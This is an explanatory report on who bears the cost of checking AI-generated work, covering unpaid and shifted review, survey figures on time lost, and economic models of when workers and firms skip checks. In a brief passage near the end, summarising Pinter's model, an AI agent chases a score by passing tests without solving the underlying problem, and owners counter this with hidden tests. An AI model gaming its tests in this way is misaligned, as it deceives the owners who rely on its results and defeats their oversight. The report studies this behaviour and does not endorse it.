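# Who pays for checking AI output in organisations

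## What does checking AI output involve, and in what ways can it be paid for?

Generative AI systems produce text, code, images or analysis in response to a written instruction, called a prompt. Organisations use them to draft reports, write software, take meeting notes and recommend decisions. The output reads fluently even when it is wrong. For example, a draft may cite a study that does not exist or leave out the fact a specialist would have put first. Checking, or verification, means finding out whether an output is correct and fit for use. Rework means fixing the faults that checking finds.

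Checking AI output takes time, and the person who spends it is often not the one whose work the AI has sped up. The deployer (the organisation that uses the system) may pay for that time, or an employee or client may give it unpaid. Sometimes nobody checks the output at all. Which of these happens matters for fairness at work, and it may also affect how many errors get caught.

Better models have not removed the need for checking. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the everyday work of the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

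### One report, from prompt to delivery

Suppose a consultant owes a client a report on whether to open a warehouse in a new region. She gives an AI system the client's sales data and a prompt, adjusts the prompt a few times, and within an hour has a twenty-page draft with tables and citations. The draft looks finished, but several separate costs remain before it can be delivered.

She has to read it and compare it with what she knows of the client, since the text alone doesn't show what has been left out. Then, for each claim that matters, she has to open the cited document, find the passage and decide whether it supports the claim. *VEX-Bench* (2026), a test set for measuring how hard AI-written misinformation is to fact-check, reports that with two cheap models, generating an article cost about 0.1 US cents and having an AI agent fact-check it cost more than 20 cents. Across all the models,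 web searches made up roughly two-thirds of the cost of checking. Deliberate misinformation is harder to check than a consultant's draft, and the checker here was a machine, but the work is similar in that most of the expense comes from searching for evidence.

Redoing the sums is quick, but confirming that the right numbers went into them means going back to the client's data. Even if the figures are accurate, the recommendation could be bad because it depends on an unstated assumption that rents will stay flat. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, describes this part of the work for scientific papers. A checker must recover the assumptions that the text leaves out and test whether the evidence supports the conclusion. Ma argues that prose makes this slow because it puts a network of claims and evidence into a single reading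 order, and the checker has to rebuild the network. With an AI draft, possibly nobody ever had that network in mind, as a human author would have.

At some point the consultant must decide to stop checking, which has its own drawback. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models this decision with a "verification budget", the most that anyone will pay to check a given task. If a human check would cost more than that, the task counts as economically unverifiable. The consultant's own limit is probably cruder, such as the client's deadline.

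She repairs any faults she finds. This rework tends to require more checking, since a corrected table may contradict a paragraph three pages later. Finally, she or her firm is responsible for the result. That responsibility can't be measured in hours, and it remains even if she skips all the other steps. If the warehouse loses money because of a false rent figure, any claim the client brings will be against her or her firm, not the AI system.

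### Why checking can cost nearly as much as doing the work

In *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden*, republished by the Kansas Press Association, the cognitive engineer Karen Feigh (2026) calls the time and mental effort of checking AI output the verification burden. Her central point is that people who write something can generally tell when it is done, or at least good enough, but checkers can't clearly tell when they are finished because they don't know whether a fault exists, where it might be or what form it might take.

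Feigh draws on several older lines of research to explain why people are bad at checking AI output. A meta-analysis of 86 studies found that people remember what they produced themselves far better than what they only read, so someone checking an AI draft is at a disadvantage compared with someone who wrote their own. Text that is easy to read also seems more credible, and AI drafts are very easy to read. Airport security screeners miss rare threats more often than common ones, because after a long run of harmless bags they expect the next one to be harmless too. Making an AI system more accurate could therefore make its remaining errors harder to find.

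People are also less motivated to check than to write, because writing produces visible progress, while an hour of checking may establish only that nothing was wrong. Feigh cites a study from two decades ago in which people working with automated decision systems grew less vigilant for this reason. She also reports that the more work a mistake takes to fix, the less likely people are to fix it. Several of these findings predate generative AI. They give good reason to expect that checking AI output is hard, but they do not measure how many hours it takes.

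OpenAI, which sells AI models to businesses, has published a measurement. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, collected 220 tasks from 44 occupations and had professionals compare AI deliverables with human ones. An expert needed 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review an AI version of it. So review alone cost about 27% as much as doing the work. The total comes much closer to parity once failed drafts enter the sum. If $M$ is the model's time, $R$ the review time, $H$ the expert's time to do the task unaided, and $w$ the share of AI drafts that turn out good enough, then the expected time for trying the AI once and falling back on the expert is

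$$T = M + R + (1 - w)H.$$

For GPT-5, a 2025 model, $M$ was about 4.5 minutes and $w$ was 39%. Adding 109 minutes of review and an average of 246 minutes of redoing gives a total of roughly 360 minutes, compared with 404 for the expert working alone. The model drafted 90 times faster than the expert, but the whole process was only 1.12 times faster. Trying the AI first saves time only if $w$ exceeds $(M + R)/H$, which is about 28% here. For the older GPT-4o, $w$ was 12.5%, so using it would have made the experts slower than working alone.

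Some of these assumptions understate the saving from using AI. The calculation assumes that every AI draft that lost to the human version is redone from scratch, although graders most often rated GPT-5's losing drafts as acceptable but weaker. It also leaves out the cost of reviewing the human's work, although firms commonly review it. However, it overstates the saving by omitting the cost of catastrophic mistakes. A later comparison on the same tasks found a larger but still moderate saving. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts using AI spent about 23% less time on average than experts without it, counting prompting, waiting, review and correction.

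### When checking is cheap

Averages across 44 occupations hide large differences between tasks. *LLM's Verification Problem* (Yang, 2026) lists cases in which checking an answer is easier than finding it: a programmer can run generated code, a calculator can confirm a sum, and a click shows whether a web address is real. Clicking the links is not enough for the warehouse report, because a working link does not show that the page supports the claim.

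Quick checking often depends on work that someone did earlier. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, mentions Leetcode, a website of programming exercises, where prepared test cases make it quick to grade a solution. The tests are written once and reused for every later solution, but they catch only the faults that their writer thought to test for. Ma wants something similar for scientific arguments, with authors recording claims, evidence and assumptions once as a linked structure so that each later checker has less work to do.

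*The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) tested AI tools on six kinds of document work from regulated finance and computed what share of the output a person would have to inspect to keep errors within 1%. When the tool gave no indication of its confidence, the share was 100%, because a reviewer had no grounds for skipping anything. When the tool had to cite its sources and state its confidence, the share fell to 49%, though errors then exceeded the limit in 3 of 20 configurations. Ahuja calculated these shares from scored outputs, mostly on clean synthetic documents, and did not observe reviewers at work. According to the paper, an AI tool pays for itself even if a person reviews everything when checking costs much less than producing, as in copying set fields out of a fund document, but not in judgement-heavy work, where checking costs nearly as much as deciding.

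According to MIT Sloan, AI adoption has so far been concentrated where people can check the output quickly, and checking will often take longer as AI is used for longer and riskier tasks. If so, the time saved in early uses is a poor guide to how much time later uses will save.

### Four ways to pay

In an invented example based on the warehouse report, a report like this took 10 hours before AI. Now drafting takes 1 hour and a proper check takes 3. The example ignores rework and assumes that staff record only the hours the project plan allows them.

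Under budgeted checking, the organisation sets aside named people, time or money for the check. The firm plans for 4 hours, including the 3 hours of checking, records 4 in its accounts, and books a saving of 6. It pays for the checking and knows that it does.

Under absorbed checking, the firm expects the consultant to check the draft but makes no allowance for it in her workload. The plan allows 1 hour, but she works 4, taking the other 3 from her evening or from another client. The true saving is still 6 hours, but the accounts record 9 because they leave out those 3 extra hours. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI-written course materials at a university, warns that for tutors on insecure contracts, an efficiency gain turns into unpaid work unless departments count checking in workload allocations. Budgeted and absorbed checking can be hard to tell apart from outside. Feigh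 mentions an executive assistant who now builds checking time into her own workflow, but that time is budgeted only if her employer has reduced her other work.

Shifted checking falls to someone who did not produce the output. The consultant sends the draft on after an hour, and a colleague, the client or a court finds out what is wrong with it. Victoria University of Wellington's *‘Like drinking from a firehose’* (2026) describes how this happens inside firms, where "content creators" prompt AI tools for proposals and reports in fields they do not know well, then send the results to expert reviewers for "sanity checks". *AI Debt* (2026) compares the practice to borrowing, except that the person who runs up the debt is often not the one who repays it. The checking can also take more than 3 hours, because a recipient who never saw the prompt or the client's data has more to reconstruct. As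 Ma points out, every new checker has to repeat that work. If four managers at the client each spend 3 hours on the report, they spend 12 hours in total.

When checking is skipped, nobody evaluates the output before it is used. This is common. According to Lockey and Gillespie (2025), in *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work*, 66% of employees who use AI at work have at some time relied on its output without evaluating it. Nobody spends 3 hours checking the draft, and if it is sound, nobody loses that time later. If it is not, the error goes undetected and causes harm later, and the size of that harm has no particular relation to the 3 hours a check would have taken.

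| Checking is | Hours recorded | Hours spent checking | Saving on paper | Who loses the 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budgeted | 4 | 3 | 6 | The organisation, which pays for them |
| Absorbed | 1 | 3 | 9 | The consultant |
| Shifted | 1 | 3 or more | 9 | A colleague, the client or another recipient |
| Skipped | 1 | 0 | 9 | Nobody at first; later, whoever bears the error |

*All figures are invented for illustration.*

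Three of the four rows look identical in the accounts. A manager who sees 1 hour recorded and 9 saved cannot tell whether the consultant spent the evening checking the draft or sent it unchecked. The organisation that budgets for checking reports the smallest saving. If the colleague who is handed the check records the time, it probably appears under another project, so the firm pays for the check without connecting it to the AI draft.

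### From checks to errors caught

Three rates describe what a system of checks achieves. Review coverage is the share of outputs that a person other than the author looks at before use. The detection rate is the share of faulty outputs that a check identifies, among those checked. The residual error rate is the share of all outputs that are faulty but still used.

Take 100 reports, again invented, of which 20 contain a serious fault. The firm reviews half of them, chosen at random, so about 10 faulty reports get a review. If reviewers identify 60% of the faults in front of them, they catch 6. The other 4 get through, along with the 10 that nobody reviewed, and the residual error rate is 14%. In general, if $f$ is the share of outputs that are faulty, $c$ the coverage and $d$ the detection rate, and if the firm repairs whatever its reviewers find, the residual error rate is

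$$r = f(1 - cd).$$

The residual error rate depends on coverage and detection only through their product. Suppose the firm goes from reviewing half its reports to reviewing all of them, but gives its reviewers no more hours, so each report gets half as much time. If detection falls from 60% to 30% as a result, the firm can truthfully say that it has doubled its coverage, but the residual error rate stays at 14%.

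This matters for any arrangement with a human in the loop, in which a person must approve, or can stop, what an AI system produces or does. A rule that a person must approve every output sets coverage at 100%, but detection still depends on the reviewer's time, knowledge and attention. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it, lowers detection. Breakthrough Journal's *When the Machine Is Usually Right* describes how a reliable system causes this bias. After seeing many correct answers, people assume the next one is correct too, and they miss the remaining errors because they have stopped checking.

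People can miss most errors even when checking is their only task. Illingworth (2026), in *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes*, reports an experiment by researchers at Stanford University and the UK AI Security Institute in which 416 people judged an AI's answers on facts, bias and unsafe actions. Participants working without an AI assistant gave the right verdict 62.5% of the time but caught only 36.7% of the wrong answers. At that detection rate, if a person reviewed all 100 reports in the invented example, about 13 of the 20 faulty ones would still reach a client.

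## Why do workers skip checks that their organisations need?

Tiredness and automation bias explain some missed errors. But even an alert worker who knows exactly how often the AI is wrong may have a good reason not to check its output. She spends the time and effort, while most of the benefit goes to her employer. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model this conflict mathematically in *Delegation and Verification under AI*. In their basic model, some workers skip checks even though nobody is biased or mistaken.

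### What the worker decides

In the model, a worker has a task that will either succeed or fail. She chooses the probability $d$ of delegating it to an AI system and, if she delegates, how much effort $s$, from 0 to 1, to put into checking the result. If she finds an error, she redoes the task herself.

The task can succeed in three ways. She does it by hand and gets it right, or the AI gets it right, or the AI gets it wrong but she notices and her own attempt succeeds. Let $p_w$ be her success rate when she works alone, $p_a$ the AI's success rate, and $\phi(s)$ the probability that she notices an AI error. The overall chance of success is then

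$$p(d,s) = (1-d)\,p_w + d\,p_a + d\,(1-p_a)\,\phi(s)\,p_w.$$

The detection function $\phi(s)$ starts at zero, because a worker who makes no effort finds nothing. It rises with effort, but by less and less. A glance at the consultant's warehouse report might reveal a missing table, while opening every citation could take all afternoon and turn up only one more fault.

Doing the task by hand costs her $C_w$ in time and effort, and checking costs $C_v(s)$. If the AI itself costs nothing to run, her expected cost is

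$$\text{cost}(d,s) = (1-d)\,C_w + d\,\big[C_v(s) + (1-p_a)\,\phi(s)\,C_w\big].$$

The last term is the effort of redoing work after she finds an error. Catching a mistake is partly bad news for her, because she then has to do the job she had hoped to avoid.

The worker gains $b_W$ from a success and loses $\ell_W$ from a failure, so her stake in getting the task right is $b_W + \ell_W$. The organisation's stake, $b_I + \ell_I$, is usually larger, and it bears only a fraction $\xi$ of her effort. It judges her by results and cannot dictate $d$ or $s$. Huang and colleagues define "worker quality" as the organisation's payoff when the worker chooses what suits her best. The name is a little unfair to the worker, because this payoff also depends on the AI and the incentives.

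### Why behaviour jumps

The worker ends up in one of three regimes: manual work, unchecked delegation or checked delegation. The paper illustrates this with a worker who succeeds 75% of the time and an AI that succeeds 65% of the time. Her stake is 14 units and the organisation's is 26, and the organisation bears 30% of her effort cost. Huang and colleagues chose these values to make the effects visible, not to describe a real workplace.

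Suppose the worker is so poor at spotting AI errors that checking is not worth her effort. If she delegates without checking, the chance of success falls by 10 percentage points and she loses 1.4 units (10% of 14). She also saves the effort of doing the task herself, so she delegates if that effort would have exceeded 1.4 units. The organisation loses 2.6 units from the same drop in success and gains only 30% of the effort saved. Manual work takes at most 5 units of effort in this example, so the organisation gains at most 1.5 units. Unchecked delegation therefore always harms the organisation here, even when it benefits the worker.

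A worker whose effort cost is 1.5 therefore delegates everything, while a colleague whose effort cost is 1.3 delegates nothing. Neither delegates only some of her tasks because, for any given level of checking, a worker's payoff is a straight line in $d$ and so is highest at one end. If delegating one task in ten raises her payoff, delegating all ten raises it more.

Checking skill produces a similar jump. Suppose a worker's burden from manual effort is set at 1.0. Below a certain level of skill, she does everything by hand. Just above it, she delegates everything and checks with about three-quarters of the maximum effort. She then catches about 35% of the AI's errors, and the overall success rate is about 74%, compared with 75% by hand. Her improvement at checking leaves the organisation slightly worse off because she starts delegating before she catches enough errors to match the success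 rate of manual work.

The switch is abrupt partly because the model is simple. When Huang and colleagues add a cost that grows with the square of $d$, some workers delegate only part of their work. When they let tasks vary in difficulty, the boundaries become even less sharp. A manager watching a real team would probably see a gradual shift. Unchecked delegation that harms the organisation still occurs in the model with either change.

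### How a better AI can lead to worse work

We again assume that the worker whose manual work takes 1.0 units of effort is a poor checker. With an AI that succeeds 65% of the time, she would lose 1.4 units of expected stake by delegating and save only 1.0 of effort, so she works by hand and succeeds 75% of the time. If the organisation then buys an AI that succeeds 70% of the time, she would lose only 0.7 by delegating, so she delegates everything without checking. Her success rate falls from 75% to 70%, even though the new AI is 5 percentage points better than the old one.

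Colleagues who were already delegating without checking produce better work with the new system, so the overall effect depends on who is on the staff. The new system risks worsening the work of people who are quick at the task itself but poor at spotting AI errors. That loss ends once the AI succeeds more than 75% of the time, because unchecked delegation then beats this worker's manual record, though the organisation might still gain from a check. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* describes an earlier model by Athey and colleagues in which people put less effort into finding out relevant facts when an AI usually makes the decision, so an organisation may do better by holding back investment in the AI's reliability.

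Overconfidence in the AI makes the loss larger. If the worker believes that the AI succeeds 70% of the time when the true figure is 65%, she makes the same choice as with the better system, and her success rate falls by 10 points instead of 5. Time limits can have a similar effect. Huang and colleagues find that when workers have too little time for manual work, some who would have done the task by hand delegate it unchecked. It is plausible that workers who have to absorb the work of checking come to skip it in this way.

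The paper also fits the model to records of one clinician reading X-rays. The clinician matched an expert panel on all 14 conditions in 44.7% of 38 cases when working alone and in 39.5% with the AI's output. The AI alone matched the panel in 36.8%. In the model's terms, the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors and would have done better working alone. This shows how to estimate the model's parameters but does not test its predictions. Huang and colleagues left out cases in which the clinician overruled a correct AI, which the model does not allow for. The clinician's recorded time was also longer with the AI than without it until they subtracted an estimate of the time spent using the interface.

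### What happens when the organisation rewards checking

An organisation that can observe checking effort can pay for it directly, whatever the worker finds. In the paper's example, the worker receives 0.2 units for each unit of effort, which cuts her cost of checking by a fifth. More workers then choose checked delegation, and fewer produce worse work than they did before AI. The reward helps most when a worker is reasonably good at checking but has little reason to do it. A worker who would find almost no errors may still choose not to check.

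Rewarding workers for results has less predictable effects. In their model, Huang and colleagues transfer one unit of the benefit from success from the organisation to the worker. Some workers then stop delegating to AI without checking its output. With others, the improvement is too small to make up for the benefit the organisation gives up. The model assumes that workers follow their incentives exactly, an assumption that experiments on bonuses and accountability can test.

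The assumption that the firm can see whether work was checked is also a strong one. A log can record that a reviewer opened forty citations, but not that she read them. If the firm pays for log entries, it may get more entries without catching more errors.

### A simpler calculation of what gets through

The following calculation is original to this report, not from Huang and colleagues, and its figures are invented. It assumes that a worker has already delegated the task and covers only how long she will spend checking.

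An AI output is faulty with probability $e$. After $s$ minutes of checking, she has found the fault, if there is one, with probability $1-\exp(-as)$, where $a$ measures how productive her checking is. Each minute costs her $c$, and each error she catches is worth $V$ to her, after subtracting the trouble of fixing it. (The letter $c$ now stands for a cost, not for review coverage.) Her expected gain is

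$$eV\big(1-\exp(-as)\big) - cs.$$

After $s$ minutes, the chance that an unnoticed fault remains is $e\exp(-as)$. Another minute is worth about $aV$ times that chance, so she continues until $aV \cdot e\exp(-as)$ has fallen to $c$. Solving for $s$ gives

$$s^* = \frac{1}{a}\ln\frac{aeV}{c}.$$

The residual error rate is the chance of a fault that remains when she stops:

$$r = e\exp(-as^*) = \frac{c}{aV}.$$

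If she checks the output, the residual error rate doesn't depend on the initial error rate $e$. She stops when the remaining risk is no longer worth another minute of her time, and that level of risk depends only on $c$, $a$ and $V$. If the output is already that reliable before she begins, she doesn't check it, and the residual error rate is $e$.

Let $a$ be 0.1, so she finds half of all errors in about 7 minutes. A minute costs her 1 dollar, and a caught error is worth 200 dollars to her. The organisation has 4,000 dollars at stake in each error and, for comparison, also values her time at 1 dollar a minute.

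| AI error rate | Minutes the worker chooses | Errors that get through | Minutes the organisation wants | Errors that would get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13.9 | 5% | 43.8 | 0.25% |
| 10% | 6.9 | 5% | 36.9 | 0.25% |
| 5% | 0 | 5% | 30.0 | 0.25% |
| 2% | 0 | 2% | 20.8 | 0.25% |

If the firm replaces an AI that is wrong 20% of the time with one that is wrong 10% of the time, 5% of the firm's outputs still contain faults, because the worker uses the whole improvement to spend less time checking. Once the AI's error rate falls to 5%, she stops checking altogether, and only further improvements reduce the number of errors that get through.

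The gap is expensive for the organisation. At a 10% error rate, another 30 minutes of checking would cost about 30 dollars and prevent about 190 dollars of expected loss. The worker won't spend those minutes if they come out of her evening. If the firm covers 80 cents of every dollar that a minute costs her, she checks for 23 minutes and the residual error rate falls to 1%. To reach the organisation's preferred 0.25%, the firm would have to cover 95 cents. This supports budgeting for checking even when staff are conscientious, because they may still care less about errors than the firm does.

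The result assumes that $a$ stays the same as the AI improves. This may be too generous, because rarer faults can be harder to spot, as they are for airport screeners. Suppose that $a$ drops from 0.1 to 0.05 when the error rate falls from 20% to 10%. The worker's stopping point is now 10%, so she doesn't check at all, and 10% of outputs reach use with a fault, twice the share before the AI improved. Real workers also check out of habit or professional pride, and few know $e$. The calculation can include pride as a larger $V$, but it can't include habit, and a habit of checking everything would protect the firm from this effect.

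### Why a whole firm might skip checks

So far, the organisation has wanted more checking than its workers carry out. *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, by Catalini, Hui and Wu, gives reasons why the organisation itself may want too little checking.

The paper compares two costs for every task. The cost to automate falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost to verify task $i$ is

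$$c_H(i) = \frac{w\,t_{fb}(i)}{S},$$

where $w$ is an expert's wage, $S$ is the expert's accumulated experience, and $t_{fb}(i)$ is the feedback latency, the time it takes for the truth about the output to come out. A programmer learns of some coding errors in milliseconds. The client may need years to learn whether the new warehouse was a good idea, and whoever approved the recommendation is answerable for it throughout. The formula therefore counts the waiting as well as the hours of reading, so it can give a very high cost for a report that takes an afternoon to check. Experience brings the cost down, but experienced people charge more. If their wages rise faster than their efficiency, hiring better checkers makes checking more expensive.

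A firm automates a task when the AI costs less than the wage, and it checks the output when verification costs less than the verification budget. Many tasks may therefore be cheap enough to automate but too expensive to check. The paper calls this the "Runaway Risk Zone". The firm has no financial reason of its own to avoid using AI there.

In the paper, the firm sets its verification budget by weighing the cost of checking against its share of the damage from unverified work. If that share is close to zero, checking brings the firm almost no benefit, and it spends as little as it can. With the invented figures above, if a faulty report does 4,000 dollars of damage and clients and third parties bear all but 200 dollars of it, the firm is in the same position as the worker was. It will choose 6.9 minutes of checking at a 10% error rate, even if its managers and staff agree about everything.

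Competition also discourages firms from checking. One firm's checking produces tools, precedents and knowledge that other firms can use, but that firm pays the whole cost. If buyers cannot tell whether work has been checked, they have little reason to pay extra for checked work, and careful firms lose business to cheaper ones. The paper's main remedy is to make deployers pay for more of the harm, through liability rules and insurance.

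Sometimes the firm doesn't know that it has AI output to check. The paper cites Mollick (2024) on "secret cyborgs", employees who use AI to produce more and hide this from their managers. A manager can hardly budget for checking AI output that looks like human work.

### Where the next checkers come from

Firms can also save money today in ways that make checking more expensive later. Catalini, Hui and Wu assume that people learn to judge work by doing it. In the simple version of their model, experience changes according to

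$$\dot{S} = T_m + T_{sim} - \delta S,$$

where $T_m$ is time spent on routine work, $T_{sim}$ is time spent on simulated practice, and $\delta$ is the rate at which experience fades. In the long run, experience settles at $(T_m + T_{sim})/\delta$. If firms halve the routine work that people do and offer no practice in its place, experience eventually halves too. At unchanged wages, the cost to verify doubles.

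The paper describes a "Missing Junior Loop". A firm that replaces its junior analysts with AI saves their salaries immediately. The shortage of senior people who can spot a bad analysis comes years later, and may well affect a different firm. Whenever the remaining experts correct the AI, they also produce training data that helps automate more of the work juniors would have learned from.

As evidence, the paper cites a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The fall was concentrated where people mainly used AI to replace work rather than assist with it. These employment figures fit the first half of the argument, but they cannot yet show that the supply of competent checkers has shrunk.

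The equation also omits time spent checking, so in this model a person could review AI drafts for ten years and gain no experience. That seems too pessimistic, because people surely learn something from checking, though perhaps less than from doing the work. If so, experience would decline more slowly than the equation implies.

### Is the cost of checking fixed by biology?

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* calls the cost to verify "biologically bottlenecked" because it depends on human time and experience. This claim is wrong if it means that the cost cannot fall much.

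Automatic tests already do some of the checking that people would otherwise do. The paper accounts for this by counting a check as execution rather than verification once it becomes measurable, as when code has to pass a unit test (a small automatic test of one part of a program). By this definition, verification always needs people, because it consists of whatever checking nobody has yet automated. The definition doesn't show how much of that work is left.

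A proof-checking program can confirm every step of a long formal proof without a person following it. Someone still has to check that the theorem is the one they wanted proved, but its statement is usually far shorter than the proof. The paper cites mathematical proofs as an example of "easy verification", where people can safely use a result without understanding how the AI found it.

Better tools also help with messier work, as Ahuja found when AI tools had to cite their sources and state their confidence. In the simplified calculation above, a tool that doubles the productivity of checking, from 0.1 to 0.2, cuts the residual error rate from 5% to 2.5%. If the AI's error rate is 10%, the worker still spends 6.9 minutes checking, so the whole benefit goes to the firm through fewer errors. The opposite happens when the firm buys a more accurate AI. Catalini, Hui and Wu also recommend better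 checking tools, and their equations allow for such tools to shorten feedback and make experts more effective.

It is easier to defend the weaker claim that checking gets cheaper, but more slowly than generating. The paper assumes this more than it shows it. Computing power appears in its formula for the cost to automate but not in its formula for human verification, so the gap between the two has to widen as computing power grows. If the same computing power also produced better tests and faster feedback, the outcome would depend on which cost fell faster, and the paper does not estimate either rate. It considers using AI to check AI, but warns that the savings may be illusory if both systems make the same mistakes.

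The claim is most convincing for work with slow feedback. A program can confirm the sums in the warehouse report tonight, and a better tool can show which lease a rent figure came from, but neither can show whether customers in the new region will still be buying in three years.

### When the owner decides and pays

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), by Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, finds that firms do not always check too little, at least when the amount of AI capacity is fixed. In the paper's model, a firm gives computing capacity to an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own. The agent pursues the firm's profit, but also a score that is worthless to the owner, such as passing a test without solving the underlying problem. The owner can pay for "verification", used here in a slightly different sense to mean measures,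 such as hidden tests, that make the agent less inclined to pursue the score.

Suppose every firm buys more verification. AI agents do more useful work, and because AI and human labour complement each other in the model, firms want to hire more people. The number of workers is fixed, so wages rise. Higher wages reduce the profit from useful AI work, which gives the agents a reason to go back to pursuing the score and removes part of the benefit. Each owner assumed wages would not change when deciding how much verification to buy, and so overestimated the return. In this setting, a small coordinated cut in verification would make people better off.

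The answer can change once misdirected AI work also threatens other firms. Pinter adds a risk of a shared loss, which grows with the total capacity that agents divert. Individual owners ignore their own contribution to this risk, so they overlook the benefit of reducing it through verification. Whether that benefit outweighs the wage effect depends on the numbers. Pinter's figures for the risk come from asking four AI models for plausible values, so they cannot show which effect is larger in practice.

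This is only a partial answer to the problem of skipped checks. The owner in Pinter's model chooses the level of verification, pays for it and receives the firm's profit, whereas the consultant with the warehouse report spends her own time protecting someone else's money. The result also holds only while firms keep the same amount of AI. If they can move money between AI capacity and verification, Pinter finds that a small coordinated shift towards verification makes people better off, because it reduces the common risk without reducing useful output.

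## How much working time goes on checking, and is it budgeted?

A worker who has to fit checking around a full workload has good reason to do less of it than her employer needs. How serious this problem is depends on how many hours checking takes and whether employers allow time for it. Since late 2025, several companies have surveyed office workers about those hours. The clearest figure for checking alone is 2.2 hours a week, from a company that sells AI tools for the workplace. There is little evidence on whether employers plan for this time, and most of it is indirect.

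### Poor AI work from colleagues

*AI-Generated “Workslop” Is Destroying Productivity* (Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues, 2025) introduced the word "workslop" for AI-generated content that looks like good work but does little to advance the task. BetterUp, which sells leadership coaching, and Stanford University's Social Media Lab did the research together. Of the 1,150 full-time US desk workers surveyed, 40% said they had received workslop in the past month.

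Recipients of AI-generated workslop lose 1 hour 56 minutes per incident, according to BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop*, and 53% of employees admit to sending it at least some of the time. Nolan (2025), in *Is AI-generated 'workslop' to blame for a lack of productivity gains?*, reports that just under half of workslop passed between colleagues at the same level, while 18% of respondents received it from people who reported to them and 16% from managers or others above them.

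Workslop shifts checking to the recipient and adds rework. Gizmodo quotes the researchers as writing that it "transfers the effort from creator to receiver". The two hours cover interpreting, correcting and redoing the work, so they don't show how long recipients took to find out what was wrong. They also include time that recipients might have lost anyway, since colleagues sent each other poor work before AI too. To isolate the time lost because of AI, a researcher would need to know how often people used to receive bad work and how long it took them to sort out.

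BetterUp has described the survey's best-known figure, 186 dollars a month, as a cost "per employee", and says that it adds up to over 9 million dollars a year for an organisation of 10,000. That total makes sense only if the cost applies to the 40% who received workslop, which makes the average across all staff about 74 dollars a month. If all 10,000 people lost 186 dollars a month, the total would be 22 million. Those affected probably dealt with more than one incident a month, because a single incident of 1 hour 56 minutes would cost 186 dollars only at a wage of 96 dollars an hour.

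### Managing AI through the week

For *The Work AI Index 2026*, Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues (2026) surveyed 6,000 full-time workers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia about their own use of AI. All of them did most of their work on a computer. The report was published by the Work AI Institute, which is part of the workplace AI company Glean. Respondents reported spending an average of 6.4 hours a week on "botsitting", the report's term for all the work of making AI usable.

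Checking takes up about a third of the 6.4 hours. Workers spent 2.2 hours supervising the AI's output, 2.3 hours giving it background information, 1.7 hours debugging and 0.2 hours on other tasks such as cleaning up. Giving background information doesn't count as checking because explaining a task to an AI system is part of delegating it, as it would be with a junior colleague.

The same workers said that AI saves them about 11 hours a week. They may well have already subtracted the time they spend botsitting from that estimate. If they didn't, the true saving is about 4.6 hours, which is 11 minus the 6.4 hours spent botsitting.

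The 2.2 hours a week also include only the supervision people actually do, and the figure would presumably be higher if everyone checked properly. On average, 39% of workers said that they sometimes deliver AI-assisted work they haven't fully checked. In professional services, such as law, accounting and consulting, the share was 28%. On average, 41% of all workers said that they sometimes deliver AI-generated work they couldn't explain if asked, and 12% knowingly send output that they believe is wrong.

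BambooHR, an HR software company, surveyed more than 1,600 salaried US workers. HR Dive reports that they spent about an hour and a half a day using AI, nearly half of it dealing with errors or rewording prompts. BambooHR converts this into about 20 days a year, or a little over 3 hours a week. Gaetano (2026) reports in *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI* that verifying AI output also cancels out some of the time it saves in accountancy.

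### When checking your own draft doesn't count

*Beyond Productivity*, a report from Workday, which sells software for managing staff and finances, estimates that about 37% of the time AI saves is lost. Hanover Research surveyed 3,200 people for the report in November 2025. Half were directors or above, and all worked at organisations with annual revenue of at least 100 million dollars.

Workday describes the 37% differently in its press release and its full report. In the press release, Workday (2026) says that the lost time goes on "fixing mistakes, rewriting content, and double-checking outputs". The full report's method note describes a narrower measure. Respondents estimated how long they spent clarifying, correcting or rewriting poor AI output "received from others", and Workday divided the total by the time respondents said they personally saved.

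That method excludes the 3 hours the consultant spends checking her own warehouse report, but would include them if she sent it unchecked and a colleague spent 3 hours repairing it. In the earlier example, she would have saved 6 hours if she checked the report herself, giving a ratio of zero, and 9 hours if she left the repair to a colleague, giving 33%. The firm spends the same number of hours either way. The 37% is therefore closer to a measure of shifted work than of checking, and it could be low even at a company whose staff spend a lot of time checking their own AI drafts.

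### Why the survey figures cannot be added together

| Survey | What the sponsor sells | Whose AI output | Activities counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BetterUp | Leadership coaching | Other people's | Interpreting, correcting and redoing | 1 hour 56 minutes per incident |
| Hinds and colleagues | Workplace AI | Mainly the worker's own | Giving context, checking, debugging, cleaning up | 6.4 hours a week |
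| Workday | Personnel and finance software | Other people's | Clarifying, correcting and rewriting | 37% of time saved |
| BambooHR's *Redesigning Work* | Personnel software | Mainly the worker's own | Fixing errors and rewording prompts | About 3 hours a week |

Adding the BetterUp hours to the 6.4 hours would count some work twice, because botsitting includes cleaning up AI work handed over by a colleague. The surveys also give different estimates of how long each clean-up takes. Workers told Hinds and colleagues that it took 19 to 23 minutes on average, depending on how heavily they used AI, while BetterUp's figure is about five times as long. BetterUp asked about work that looked finished but lacked substance, which may have led respondents to recall the worst cases.

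All four surveys rely on people's own estimates. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has also surveyed people about AI and productivity, and it thinks the most severe problem with such surveys is that respondents struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately (METR, 2026). Workday's question is hard because respondents have to remember a week of documents, guess which of them AI wrote, and separate the time spent repairing them from ordinary editing.

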